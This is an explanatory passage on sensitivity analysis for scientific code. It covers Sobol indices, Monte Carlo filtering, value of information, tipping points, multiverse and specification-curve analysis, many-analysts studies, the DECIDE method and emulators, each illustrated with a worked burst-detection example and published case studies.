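| Parameter | Share of the variance of Y | First-order index on failure | Total-effect index on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (window) | 91% | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| T (threshold) | 4% | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| G (merge gap) | 4% | 0.12 | 0.82 |

A researcher with time to justify only one or two settings would choose the window based on the first column, but the other two settings based on the last.

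The gap between the two rankings can be even wider when the conclusion is a comparison. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that compared three Swiss sites for burying nuclear waste by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate of rock uplift had a large Sobol index at every site, so it strongly affected the estimated probability of exposure. But faster uplift made exposure more likely at all three sites, and the same site stayed safest whatever the rate, so uplift hardly affected the choice of site on this criterion. A laboratory script that compares two groups may well contain similar settings, which raise or lower both groups' results together.

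### Monte Carlo filtering

The runs of a probabilistic sensitivity analysis can also show which parameters make the conclusion fail, with no extra runs. In Monte Carlo filtering, a tool splits the runs into those where the conclusion failed and those where it held, then compares each parameter's distribution in the two groups. A parameter unrelated to the failures should have about the same distribution in both. According to Raguet and Marrel, the idea dates back at least to work by Spear and Hornberger in environmental science in 1980, and many papers call it regional sensitivity analysis.

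The usual measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov distance. For each value x, the share of runs in which the parameter is at or below x is calculated separately for the failing runs and the other runs. The distance is the largest absolute difference between the two shares at any x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

In the burst example, only one specification fails, and it has the 100-millisecond window, as do three of the seven others. With equal chances, the shares are 1 and 3/7, so the distance is 4/7. For the threshold and the merge gap, the failing specification has the alternative value, as do three of the seven others, so the distance is again 4/7. With the expert's probabilities, the distance is 0.31 for the window and 0.82 for both the threshold and the merge gap. These distances equal the total-effect indices only because a single combination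 fails. In general, the two measures differ.

*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of a method for valuing investments, recommends filtering particularly when the output is a yes or no or depends on a threshold, so it suits scientific conclusions well. Filtering also shows which parameter values go with failure. A researcher can learn, for example, that the failures occur when a threshold is set at the 90th percentile, which is more useful than a single index for that threshold.

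Raguet and Marrel point out several weaknesses, one of which is that failures may be too rare to compare. At a failure rate of 2.8%, 1,000 runs would contain about 28 failures, and at the usual 5% significance level a distance below roughly 0.26 could be chance. The window's distance of 0.31 would only just pass. With 20 parameters, about one harmless parameter could also pass by chance at that level.

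Filtering can also miss parameters that act only in combination. Suppose the burst conclusion failed whenever a laboratory changed the threshold or the merge gap but not both. Half of the failing runs would then have the higher threshold, as would half of the others. The distance would be 0 for both parameters, although together they fully determine the result and each would have a total-effect index of 1 on failure. A tool that uses filtering should therefore compare pairs of parameters as well as single ones.

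The Kolmogorov distance also requires ordered values, but many analysis choices, such as which statistical test to use, have no order. For these choices, a tool can instead compare the share of each option in the two groups.

### What is it worth to know a parameter?

Filtering and the indices on failure do not measure how much a changed conclusion matters. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that the existing measures in medicine covered only the likelihood that a decision would change, not the resulting change in benefit. They proposed the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which is the average gain from learning a parameter's true value before making a decision.

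The calculation needs a decision and a pay-off. Suppose a clinic will act on the burst result, perhaps by adopting a test for the disease, if the expected value of Y is positive. It gains Y by acting, which is a loss if Y is negative, and gets nothing otherwise. The value of learning parameter xᵢ is then

EVPPIᵢ = E[max(0, E(Y | xᵢ))] − max(0, E(Y)).

The last term is the clinic's expected outcome if it decides now, and the term before it is the expected outcome if it learns xᵢ first. If every value is equally likely, Y averages 3.5, so the clinic acts. If it learns that the window is 100 milliseconds, the average falls to 0.5, which is still positive, so the clinic still acts and gains nothing from knowing. Learning any one of the other parameters wouldn't change the decision either.

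Learning both the window and the threshold can change the decision. If the window is 100 milliseconds and the threshold is the 90th percentile, Y is either 0.5 or −1 depending on the merge gap, and averages −0.25. The clinic would then avoid an average loss of 0.25 by not acting. This combination occurs a quarter of the time, so the information is worth 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

| What the clinic learns | Lowest average Y it could face | Value of the information |
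|---|---|---|
| Any one parameter | 0.5 or more | 0 |
| Threshold and merge gap | 2 | 0 |
| Window and threshold, or window and merge gap | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| All three | −1 | 0.125 |

As the table shows, learning a group of parameters together can be worth more than the sum of learning each one alone. A tool that computed the value only for single parameters would report zero for all three, and the conclusion might look safe. The values also depend on which parameters are already fixed. If a protocol sets the window at 100 milliseconds, learning the threshold alone becomes worth 0.125.

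Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, say that a measure of sensitivity should capture both how likely a change is and what effect it has. They explain the measure as the probability that the decision changes multiplied by the average loss avoided when it does, which is 1/8 × 1 for all three parameters here.

Felli and Hazen tested the method on a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer, in which surgery followed by radiation came out best, with 108 quality-adjusted weeks of extra survival. The original analysts had varied parameters one or two at a time and judged the decision sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen turned the paper's ranges into probability distributions and found that knowing the true value of any one of those five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable parameter to know was the chance of disease-free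 survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts had not flagged. This is only one example, and Felli and Hazen had to choose the distributions themselves, but it suggests that changing parameters one or two at a time can flag parameters that matter little and miss ones that matter more.

Ranking parameters by how likely they are to change a decision can also give a different order from ranking them by the value of learning them. Straub and colleagues use a hypothetical choice between three flood defences, where the middle one is the best value. Learning the location parameter of the flood load would change that choice 37% of the time, and learning the true strength of the cheapest defence would change it 36% of the time. But learning the strength is worth €459,000, compared with €336,000 for the location parameter, because the changes it causes save more money. The cheapest defence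 is also an option that the decision-maker had rejected, so a tool that varied only the settings of the preferred option would never examine its strength.

According to the same paper, if the loss from a decision grows with the square of the error in an estimate of the output Y, a parameter's first-order Sobol index equals the value of learning that parameter as a share of the value of learning all of them. Sobol indices are therefore the right measure for a researcher who wants to predict Y as accurately as possible. They may mislead a researcher who wants to know whether Y is above zero, because that question has a different kind of loss.

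Straub and colleagues use a model of a flood basin on the Danube to show that information values can change greatly while Sobol indices do not. The basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million in damage, so the model favoured building it. The most important of three uncertain factors was indirect damage, such as lost business. Its Sobol index was 0.34 and its information value was €215,000, which is the most that a study of indirect damage would be worth. These figures used a discount rate of 2% a year, the rate at which future benefits lose value. With a rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million. The Sobol indices stayed the same, but the information values fell practically to zero, because learning more about any single factor would not change the decision.

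#### Calculating it from existing runs

Calculating the EVPPI directly would take a separate set of runs for every possible value of the parameter. The usual shortcut is to plot Y against the parameter, using the runs from the probabilistic analysis, and fit a smooth curve. The curve's height at each value of the parameter estimates the average Y at that value. Knowing the parameter would change the decision wherever the curve crosses zero, and the EVPPI is the average loss avoided. Straub and colleagues needed only 200 evaluations of their flood model and a straight line for each factor, though each evaluation averaged 3,600 simulations of the random flood process. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, attribute the measure's growing use in health economics partly to such fast methods.

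#### Limits for scientific code

In health economics the pay-off is money, and the measure can guide research spending. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone*, which compares ways of preventing infection and fever after a stroke, estimates that knowing every parameter would be worth €8,959 per person. The outcomes of patients who received all three drugs contributed the most, €3,353. A new study would capture only part of the total, between €1,697 and €7,549 per person depending on its size.

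Most scientific claims have no agreed pay-off, so a tool would need an invented one, as in the burst example. More fundamentally, perfect information may not exist for some parameters. A study can measure how stroke patients fare, but no study will reveal the "true" detection threshold if several are equally defensible. EVPPI therefore suits parameters that represent facts, such as a reaction rate, better than it suits analysis choices.

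A low value of information can also be falsely reassuring. Pollard and colleagues found that knowing every parameter in the diabetes model was worth £15.25 per person, and that more data on the package's effectiveness were worth nothing. Yet the three alternative analyses that overturned their result all used different evidence about the package's effectiveness. The calculation could not capture this risk because the distributions did not include it.

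### Tipping points

A tipping point is the parameter value at which the conclusion changes. Finding it requires no probabilities. The tool reports the value, and the researcher judges whether it is defensible.

To find a tipping point, a tool can run the program at the current value and at an extreme one. If the conclusion holds at the first and fails at the second, the tool tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the change occurs, and repeats. Testing five midpoints narrows a search between the 75th and 99th percentiles to a range of less than one percentile. The search assumes that the conclusion changes only once, so it will miss a failure in the middle of the range if the conclusion holds again at the end.

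In the burst example, if the effects grow in proportion to the change, the threshold alone would have to reach the 95th percentile to bring Y down to zero, or the merge gap alone would have to reach 60 milliseconds. Both values lie beyond the alternatives that the researcher considered. When the two parameters move together, the tipping points are much closer:

| Detection threshold (percentile) | Merge gap at which Y reaches zero |
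|---|---|
| 75th (current) | 60 ms |
| 80th | 50 ms |
| 85th | 40 ms |
| 90th | 30 ms |
| 95th | 20 ms (current) |

The table shows the risk to the conclusion better than the eight specifications did. A laboratory that uses the 90th percentile loses the conclusion once the merge gap reaches 30 milliseconds, below the 50 in the original grid. At the 90th percentile with a 50-millisecond merge gap, shortening the window from 100 milliseconds to below about 92 would restore the conclusion.

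With 20 parameters, no table can show the whole boundary. Raguet and Marrel describe how structural engineers instead search for the most probable failure point, the likeliest combination of values at which the structure fails. They can then estimate the probability of failure from the shape of the boundary near that point. This approximation is poor if the boundary is irregular, but the point would still be a good warning because it shows the most plausible way for the conclusion to fail.

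How close a tipping point seems depends on the range the analyst searches. *Blinatumomab for treatment of children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in Hong Kong* looked for tipping points within each parameter's 95% confidence interval or known limits, or within 20% either side of its value if neither was available. For parameters searched within 20%, the analysis would have missed a tipping point 25% away, even if that value was plausible.

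One way to account for plausibility is to combine tipping points with random draws. *Value-based pricing of brensocatib for frequently exacerbating non-cystic fibrosis bronchiectasis in China* calculates, for each of 10,000 draws, the highest yearly price at which a lung drug would still be cost-effective. The median was 11,611 yuan, and 95% of the draws lay between 4,145 and 19,324. The drug was not cost-effective in any draw at the assumed price of 120,000 yuan. These results show both that the conclusion is safe and how far the price would have to fall to change it. Switching off the part of the model that deals with lung function lowered the median break-even price to 954 yuan, well below the original interval. This is a large effect for one modelling choice, but it only strengthens the conclusion.

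Tipping points are especially useful for parameters that are policy choices, for which a probability makes little sense. In the Danube study, the discount rate is such a choice. The basin is worth building at 2% but stops being worth building at about 2.5%, and no measurement can show which rate is correct. NICE, which evaluates treatments for the health service in England, avoids debating the rate by fixing it at 3.5% for costs and health effects. It considers 1.5% only under set conditions, for example when a treatment restores people who would otherwise die to nearly full health for a very long time. Where a field has such a rule, a tool should follow it and report the tipping point separately.

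### Are the distributions just guesses?

An obvious objection to the method is that the expert's probability of 0.2 for the 90th percentile is a guess, so the 2.8% is a guess too. Some researchers go further and argue that probabilities should describe only real randomness, such as next year's highest flood, and never a lack of knowledge. Straub and colleagues disagree, and say that most of their field does too. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, or simply as a practical way to do the calculation.

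The probability assigned to a setting in a script is ambiguous. It could be the share of laboratories that use the 90th percentile, which somebody could count, or the expert's confidence that the 90th percentile is the better choice. The two can differ a lot if a poor choice is common in the field. A tool should state which one it uses.

Analysts who avoid distributions still have to guess, because a range of 20% either side is a guess, and so is counting all eight specifications equally. Felli and Hazen consider it an advantage that their method makes decision-makers state their beliefs early. Other people can then dispute those beliefs, which is difficult when they are hidden in the choice of a range. The analyst can also test the distributions with a simulation check like the one Bürkner and colleagues describe.

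The most practical reply is to try other distributions. In the burst example, the probability of failure is (1 − w) × t × g, where w, t and g are the probabilities of the three alternatives. Suppose experts can agree only that w lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and that t and g lie between 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of failure then lies between 0.5% and 14.4%. This takes no further runs, because only the weights of the eight values of Y change.

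A tool can also calculate how probable the alternatives would have to be for the risk to become too high. With w at 0.3, the risk reaches 5% when t and g are both about 0.27, only slightly above the expert's 0.2. A researcher hoping to report a risk below 5% should therefore not rely on the 2.8%. In a different program, the risk might stay below 5% for any probabilities an expert could defend, and the exact guesses would hardly matter.

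Raguet and Marrel discuss a related method by Lemaître, which measures how much the probability of failure changes when an input's distribution changes slightly. In the burst example, raising t from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the risk by 1.4 percentage points, while raising w by the same amount lowers it by 0.4 points. The probability for the threshold therefore deserves more care than the one for the window. Raguet and Marrel find such changes somewhat artificial when the true distributions are unknown. But the method seems most useful to a sensitivity analysis tool in that case, because it shows which guesses need an expert's attention.

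None of these replies helps with an alternative that nobody included. Reweighting cannot give probability to a specification the tool never ran. NICE's manual asks for sensitivity analyses wherever an assumption or input has plausible alternatives. Many of those assumptions are choices between methods, which have no natural scale to draw values from.

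## What if the choice is a method and not a number?

Some choices, such as using a mean or a median, or keeping or dropping a participant, have options but no range or order. A tool can only switch to another option and rerun the program. It can't move in small steps or search for a tipping point, as it could with a threshold by trying the 80th percentile between the 75th and the 90th.

A single switch between methods can overturn a conclusion. Suppose the burst script compared only five patients, who had 10, 11, 12, 13 and 34 bursts per minute, with five volunteers, who had 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The patients' mean is 16 and the volunteers' is 14, so Y is 2 and the conclusion holds. If the script uses medians instead, Y is −2. If it uses means but drops the patient with 34 bursts as a faulty recording, Y is −2.5. Measuring a different outcome, such as the share of time spent in bursts, could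 also reverse the result if the patients' bursts were frequent but short.

The study of hurricane names involved choices of the same kind. The researchers left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), because including them made the deaths vary too much for the statistical model. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) points out that the researchers decided this after running the model with both storms. It adds that a textbook by one of the hurricane researchers lists 35 ways to deal with such excess variation. Dropping outliers is one of them, and the list has no natural order.

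### Multiverse analysis, step by step

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced multiverse analysis using data from two earlier studies. In those studies, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius asked 275 women, and then another 502, about their menstrual cycles, relationships and religious beliefs. They also asked the second group about politics, including whether they preferred Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. They reported that on the fertile days of their cycle, single women were less religious and more likely to favour Obama, while women in relationships were more religious and more likely to favour Romney.

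The multiverse analysis went as follows:

1. List the choices involved in preparing the data, with defensible options for each. Steegen et al. found five choices.
2. Combine the options in every possible way and discard the combinations that contradict themselves. The second study had 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations. In 60 of them, one step relied on the cycle length that a woman reported and another on the length calculated from her dates. That left 210.
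3. Run the original statistical test on each of the 210 resulting datasets.
4. Count how often the conclusion holds, then look at which options it depends on.

| Analysis choice | Options | Original option |
|---|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as fertile | 5 | days 7 to 14, compared with days 17 to 25 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 3 | from the dates of the last two periods |
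| Who counts as single | 3 | women not dating, and women "dating or involved with only one partner" |
| Whether to drop women with unusually short or long cycles | 3 | keep them |
| Whether to drop women who were unsure of their dates | 2 | keep them |

Steegen et al. wanted options that would be hard to dispute, so they took them from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators where they could. All five definitions of the fertile days came from that group.

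The conclusion in each case is that fertility affects single women and women in relationships differently, with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Outcome | Original p-value | Specifications with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 6% of 120 |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 42% of 210 |
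| Economic attitudes, second study | not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes, second study | 0.001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference, second study | 0.004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference, second study | 0.002 | 57% of 210 |

If there were no real effect, about 5% of tests would be significant on average, so the 6% for religiosity in the first study gives almost no support to the published claim. The four outcomes near 50% are harder to interpret, and Steegen et al. say that researchers should reserve judgement unless they have strong arguments for particular options.

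A one-at-a-time analysis would have been much more reassuring. For religiosity in the second study, ten permitted specifications differ from the original in a single choice, and nine of them are significant. Either counting dating women as in a relationship or dropping women who were unsure of their dates gives a p-value of 0.02 or less on its own, but doing both raises it to 0.07.

For social attitudes, the result depends almost entirely on how women who are "dating or involved with only one partner" are classified. The other four choices can be combined in 70 ways, and at least 65 of these specifications are significant if the women count as single, but none is if they count as being in a relationship. A tool that flagged this choice would also direct the researcher to a problem in the questionnaire, which put two different situations into one answer. Steegen et al. recommend rewording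 that answer, which would cut the specifications from 210 to 70. They also recommend developing a more precise way of assessing fertility, and mention a hormone test as an alternative to counting days.

A p-value can also rise because an option removes participants and leaves too few to detect the same effect. A tool should therefore record the estimate and the number of participants in each run along with the p-value. Otherwise it may report that a choice reverses an effect when it only makes the effect harder to measure.

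Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, stops them from picking the option that gives the best result. Readers still need these reruns to see what the other options would have given.

### Specification curves

A specification curve displays the same kind of runs in one picture and adds a statistical test. The analyst again starts by listing the reasonable specifications, then sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. Rows of dots underneath show which options produced each estimate. For social attitudes in the fertility data, the curve would have 210 points, and the dots for the two ways of classifying dating women would presumably gather at opposite ends.

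The third step is a joint test of all the specifications. They all use the same participants, so if chance makes one specification significant, it will probably make many similar ones significant too. The 42% for religiosity could therefore come from a single unlucky sample. The joint test measures how often data with no real effect would produce a curve as extreme as the observed one.

Simonsohn and colleagues treated hurricane names as random, so they could create datasets with no effect by shuffling the names among the storms. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets. Of these, 425 had at least 37 significant specifications, the number found in the real data, which gives a p-value of 0.85. The fertility data would need bootstrapping instead, because women were not randomly assigned to days of their cycle. Bootstrapping builds the comparison datasets by resampling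 the original data.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs. In all 90 specifications, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers, and the difference was significant in 85. Shuffled data almost never produced that many significant results (p < 0.002), but quite often the effect had the same direction in all 90 specifications (p = 0.125). A tool that reported "all 90 specifications agree" would therefore make the evidence sound stronger than it is.

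The joint test can also work with some flawed specifications. In a simulation for the 2020 paper, five regressions that made a wrong assumption about the data each found an effect that wasn't there more than 40% of the time. The joint test of all five did so only about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

For a sensitivity analysis tool, the joint test is a supplement. It checks whether the data contain any effect, and it can clearly indicate one even if a single defensible option makes the effect disappear.

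### What happens when many analysts choose for themselves?

In a multiverse analysis, one team imagines what other researchers might have done. Several projects have instead given the same data to many teams and compared what the teams did.

The football data that ForkSCOPE used, on skin tone and red cards, come from the best-known of these projects, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018). In that project, 29 teams with 61 analysts worked with data on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. The teams commented on each other's methods before running their final analyses.

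The 29 teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different sets of variables. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences. Checking the quality of each analysis would therefore not have made the results agree.

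Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues recorded every step of each team's work, expecting the teams' choices to explain these differences, but the choices explained very little of them.

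Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams did not all test the same hypothesis. The data contained six measures of support, covering areas such as pensions, housing and healthcare, and several measures of immigration. A result about pensions need not match one about housing. Breznau and Rinke agree in *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that careful definition of the hypothesis matters, but say they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Some of the spread probably came from teams answering different questions, but a scientist who asks a coding assistant to "test whether immigration reduces support for social policies" leaves the choice of measures open too.

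*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023) describes a project in which 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans and no two prepared the data in the same way. Different methods do not always lead to different conclusions, though. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 individuals and groups analysed measurements of brain activity taken with infrared light, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

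The broadest evidence comes from a 2026 study by Aczel and colleagues. According to the summary in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026), independent analysts reanalysed each of 100 published social science findings at least five times. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite one. The other 40% presumably found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. If so, about three quarters of the reanalyses agreed with the original on the direction of the effect, though most did not reproduce its size.

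### Finding the choice responsible

Two teams usually differ in many choices at once, so a comparison between them can't show which choice separated their results. Rewolinski and colleagues propose a method, DECIDE, that compares only specifications that differ in one choice. To measure the importance of a choice i:

1. Fix all the other choices at one setting, called b, and collect the output Y for every option c of choice i.
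2. Measure how spread out these outputs are.
3. Do the same for every other setting of b, and summarise the spreads in one number.

In symbols,

Total(i) = Λ_b [ Φ_c f(c, b) ],

where f(c, b) is the output Y, Φ_c is a measure of spread across the options, such as the variance or the range, and Λ_b is a summary across the settings of the other choices, such as the average or the maximum. Reversing the order gives the main importance:

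Main(i) = Φ_c [ Λ_b f(c, b) ].

The first-order index measures how much the average of Y differs between the options for a choice, with each average taken over all the other choices. It captures the effect of the choice on its own, while the total-order index also includes its interactions with other choices.

If Φ is the variance and Λ is the average, these become

Total(i) = E[V(Y | x₋ᵢ)] and Main(i) = V[E(Y | xᵢ)].

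Dividing these quantities by V(Y) gives exactly the total-effect and first-order Sobol indices, provided that the grid of specifications is complete and the choices are independent of each other. Sobol indices work for methods as well as numbers because they are calculated from the outputs for each option and don't require a distance between options. On a complete grid, calculating them takes no random sampling, so they have no sampling error.

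#### An example with three choices

Rewolinski and colleagues built an example to compare DECIDE with the usual approach, which fits a statistical model that predicts Y from the choices and ranks the choices by their weight in the model. In the example, Y is the accuracy of a program. Switching either of the first two choices always changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, but whether it rises or falls depends on the other one. Switching the third choice always changes accuracy by 4 points, in the same direction whatever the first two are. The table shows one set of outputs that behaves this way, in points above the lowest accuracy.

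| First choice | Second choice | Third choice: A | Third choice: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 9 |
| A | B | 0 | 4 |
| B | A | 0 | 4 |
| B | B | 5 | 9 |

For the first choice, the two outputs in each of the four comparisons are 5 points apart. Their variance is 2.5² = 6.25 in every comparison, so the total importance is 6.25. The second choice has the same total importance. For the third, the outputs are 4 points apart, so the total importance is 2² = 4.

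The first and second choices each have a main importance of 0, because Y averages 4.5 with either option. For the third choice, the averages are 2.5 and 6.5, so its main importance is 4, the same as its total importance.

A linear regression without interaction terms therefore gives the first two choices a weight of zero and ranks the third first. Rewolinski and colleagues scored the choices in several ways based on random forests, averaged over ten random seeds, and the third choice came first every time. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by one choice at a time. Splitting by the first choice alone doesn't separate high accuracy from low, so the trees tend to start with the third. Each tree is also trained on only some of the eight specifications, and its predictions for the rest drift towards the overall average, which hides the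 interaction.

The regression's answer would be right for a researcher who wants to know which choice shifts the result reliably, but it is wrong for a tool that has to warn which choice can change the result most. The example also puts random forests at a disadvantage, because they usually train on far more than eight data points.

#### Two real multiverses

Rewolinski and colleagues also fitted linear regressions to the outputs of two real multiverses. The adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation that a regression explains, was 0.816 for the fertility data and 0.490 for the hurricane data. The hurricane regression also missed the specifications with the largest values.

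A poor fit doesn't always spoil the ranking. For the fertility data, regression, DECIDE and a method based on random forests all ranked the classification of single women first and the definition of fertile days second, the two choices that Steegen et al. had also singled out. For the hurricane data, all three methods ranked the type of regression model first, but they differed in where they ranked the choice of whether to use the logarithm of the property damage. This choice had a total importance of 1.035, third of the seven choices, and a main importance of 0.001, the lowest. Regression also ranked it last, so an analyst who relied on regression would have dismissed a choice that matters only in combination with others. How to score the femininity of a name had the lowest total importance, though one might expect it to be crucial.

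No one knows the true importance of the choices in real data, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether each method ranked the remaining choices in the same order after they fixed one. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the order did not change.

| Method | Fertility data | Hurricane data |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE, total importance | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, with interactions | 0.88 | 0.85 |
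| DECIDE, main importance | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Linear regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |

DECIDE's lead over the random forest with interactions is small, so most of the improvement over regression seems to come from accounting for interactions. DECIDE has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.2 seconds on the hurricane data compared with 7.3 for the random forest. Both times are trivial compared with the time needed to run the specifications, but the random forest with interactions became impractical for the two largest multiverses tested, which had 20,004 and 40,966 specifications.

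Interactions may also help explain the puzzle in the immigration study. According to Rewolinski and colleagues, a team that included Andrea Saltelli and Breznau computed Sobol indices for those data in 2025 and found that interactions between choices caused most of the variation. An analysis of each choice's separate effect would then explain little, even if the choices together explained a lot. This isn't certain, because 73 teams can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, which makes it hard to tell an interaction from a peculiarity of one team.

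### When a rare combination does the damage

The average can hide a choice that is usually harmless but occasionally has a large effect. Rewolinski and colleagues constructed a case with 12 two-option choices and 4,096 specifications. The twelfth choice has no effect unless six others all take their second option, and then it cuts accuracy by 30 percentage points. This drop occurs in 32 specifications, fewer than 1%. The twelfth choice ranks last when the variance measures spread and the average summarizes it, but first, with a score of 0.30, when the range and the maximum replace them.

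The six choices that together make the twelfth dangerous each raise accuracy by 2 points on their own, so a researcher who improved the program one step at a time would probably adopt all six.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, since a single odd specification can put a choice at the top of the list. To warn about a conclusion, a tool could use F, which is 1 when the conclusion fails and 0 when it holds. With the range as the spread and the average as the summary, DECIDE then gives the share of settings in which switching a choice changes the conclusion. In the original burst example, each parameter has four such comparisons, and switching it changes the conclusion in one of them, so each scores 25%. This score is easier to explain to a researcher than a share of variance, and the tool can list the specifications behind it.

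#### Gaps in the grid

Real grids often have gaps because some options don't go together. DECIDE handles three cases separately:

- If one choice completely determines another, it merges the two and gives them one score.
- If a choice matters only in some specifications, it scores the choice on those alone and reports how many there were. For example, the choice of a prior (a starting assumption in Bayesian statistics) has no effect on methods that don't use one. Including them would pull the score towards zero.
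- If an option exists only in combination with certain others, DECIDE fills the gap with a summary of the closest matching specifications. The link with Sobol indices is then only approximate.

The scores also depend on the list of choices, and leaving one out can change the ranking of the others.

### What the software automates

Writing hundreds of versions of a script by hand is slow and error-prone, so several tools automate it. With Boba, released in 2021, an analyst writes the shared code once and lists the options at each place where the versions differ. Boba then generates a script for every combination and displays the results. It can also rank choices by the Kolmogorov distance between the results for different options, the same measure that Monte Carlo filtering uses. The `multiverse` package for R works similarly, but the analyst writes the options directly in the R code, along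 with conditions that rule out contradictory combinations.

RobustiPy, a free Python library from Oxford's Demographic Science Unit, is mainly for regression. The researcher supplies the possible outcome measures and control variables, and the library fits the model for the different combinations. It estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, averages across models, and checks how well the models predict unseen data. The last check is useful because a result can be stable across every specification even when the models predict almost nothing. Its developers demonstrated it on five simulations and ten real examples from economics, sociology, psychology and medicine.

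All three tools need a person to provide the options. RobustiPy's developers say that weak assumptions do not become reliable by being tested many times.

The software also has to handle runs that fail. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that researchers should report which combinations crash or never reach a stable answer. Researchers often change a setting to get past such a problem without mentioning it in the paper, so the published specification may be one of the few that ran. A tool that silently dropped failed runs would hide this, and its percentages would describe only the combinations that worked.

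Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. They varied six choices, including the statistical model and the keywords used to identify articles about China, which gave 144 specifications. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, and in most the 95% interval also excluded zero. The conclusion is therefore completely robust if it only requires a positive estimate, but somewhat less so if the interval must also exclude zero.

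Linde and colleagues recommend running only the most important combinations when each run takes a lot of computation, and choosing them in advance, since this selection is itself an analysis choice. Even when each run takes little computation, there can be too many combinations to run them all. In a study of British teenagers' wellbeing and digital technology use, the defensible options produced about 604 million specifications, and the researchers ran 20,004 of them.

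## How can the number of reruns be cut?

Rerunning a program many times is impractical if one run takes hours or days, as it can for climate or fluid-flow models. If a program has 20 parameters and takes a day to run, one-at-a-time analysis would take three weeks, Morris screening seven months, and Sobol indices 62 years. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait, but few research groups could pay for the 22,528 runs that Sobol indices would need.

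A tool can reduce the number of reruns by training a fast substitute for the program, reweighting results it already has, calculating derivatives, or deriving a formula from the code. Each method relies on an assumption about the program and fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Emulators

An emulator is a statistical model that predicts Y for specifications that nobody has run. Oakley and O’Hagan (2004), in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis of complex models*, use a kind called a Gaussian process. They treat the program as an unknown function because, although its code is known, nobody knows Y for a specification before running it. They also assume that the function is smooth, so each run gives some information about similar specifications. In their examples, the correlation between the outputs of two specifications x and x′ is

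c = exp[−Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²].

The correlation between the outputs of two specifications is 1 when the specifications are identical and falls towards 0 as their parameter values get further apart. The method estimates bᵢ from the runs, and bᵢ is large if Y changes quickly with parameter i.

Suppose the best guess for Y before any runs is 3.5, with a standard deviation of 3, and the first run gives 2. The prediction for another specification is then 3.5 + c(2 − 3.5), with a standard deviation of 3√(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the two specifications' results.

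| Correlation with the first run | Predicted Y | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same specification) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.15 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 3 |

An emulator predicts the code's output by combining the results of all the runs. The tool can then calculate Sobol indices from the emulator, which is fast enough to evaluate thousands of times. Because the emulator gives a standard deviation for each prediction, the tool can also calculate a standard error for each index.

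Oakley and O'Hagan tested this on an invented function with 15 inputs, whose true indices they could calculate. From 250 runs, they estimated all 15 first-order indices to within one standard error, which was about one percentage point for the most influential inputs. Saltelli and colleagues told them that the usual sampling method would need 15,360 runs for the same precision. Oakley and O'Hagan also analysed a simulator of an oil field with 40 uncertain inputs, using only 101 runs. Three inputs accounted for about 94% of the variance in the pressure at one well, and the other 37 for about 4%.

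To check a conclusion, a tool should emulate Y and then apply the test, rather than emulate the test result, which jumps between true and false and is badly fitted by a smooth curve. The emulator's standard deviation also helps in choosing where to run the program next. If the emulator predicts a Y of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.3, there is about a one in three chance that Y is below zero, so a run there would be useful.

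#### A weather model

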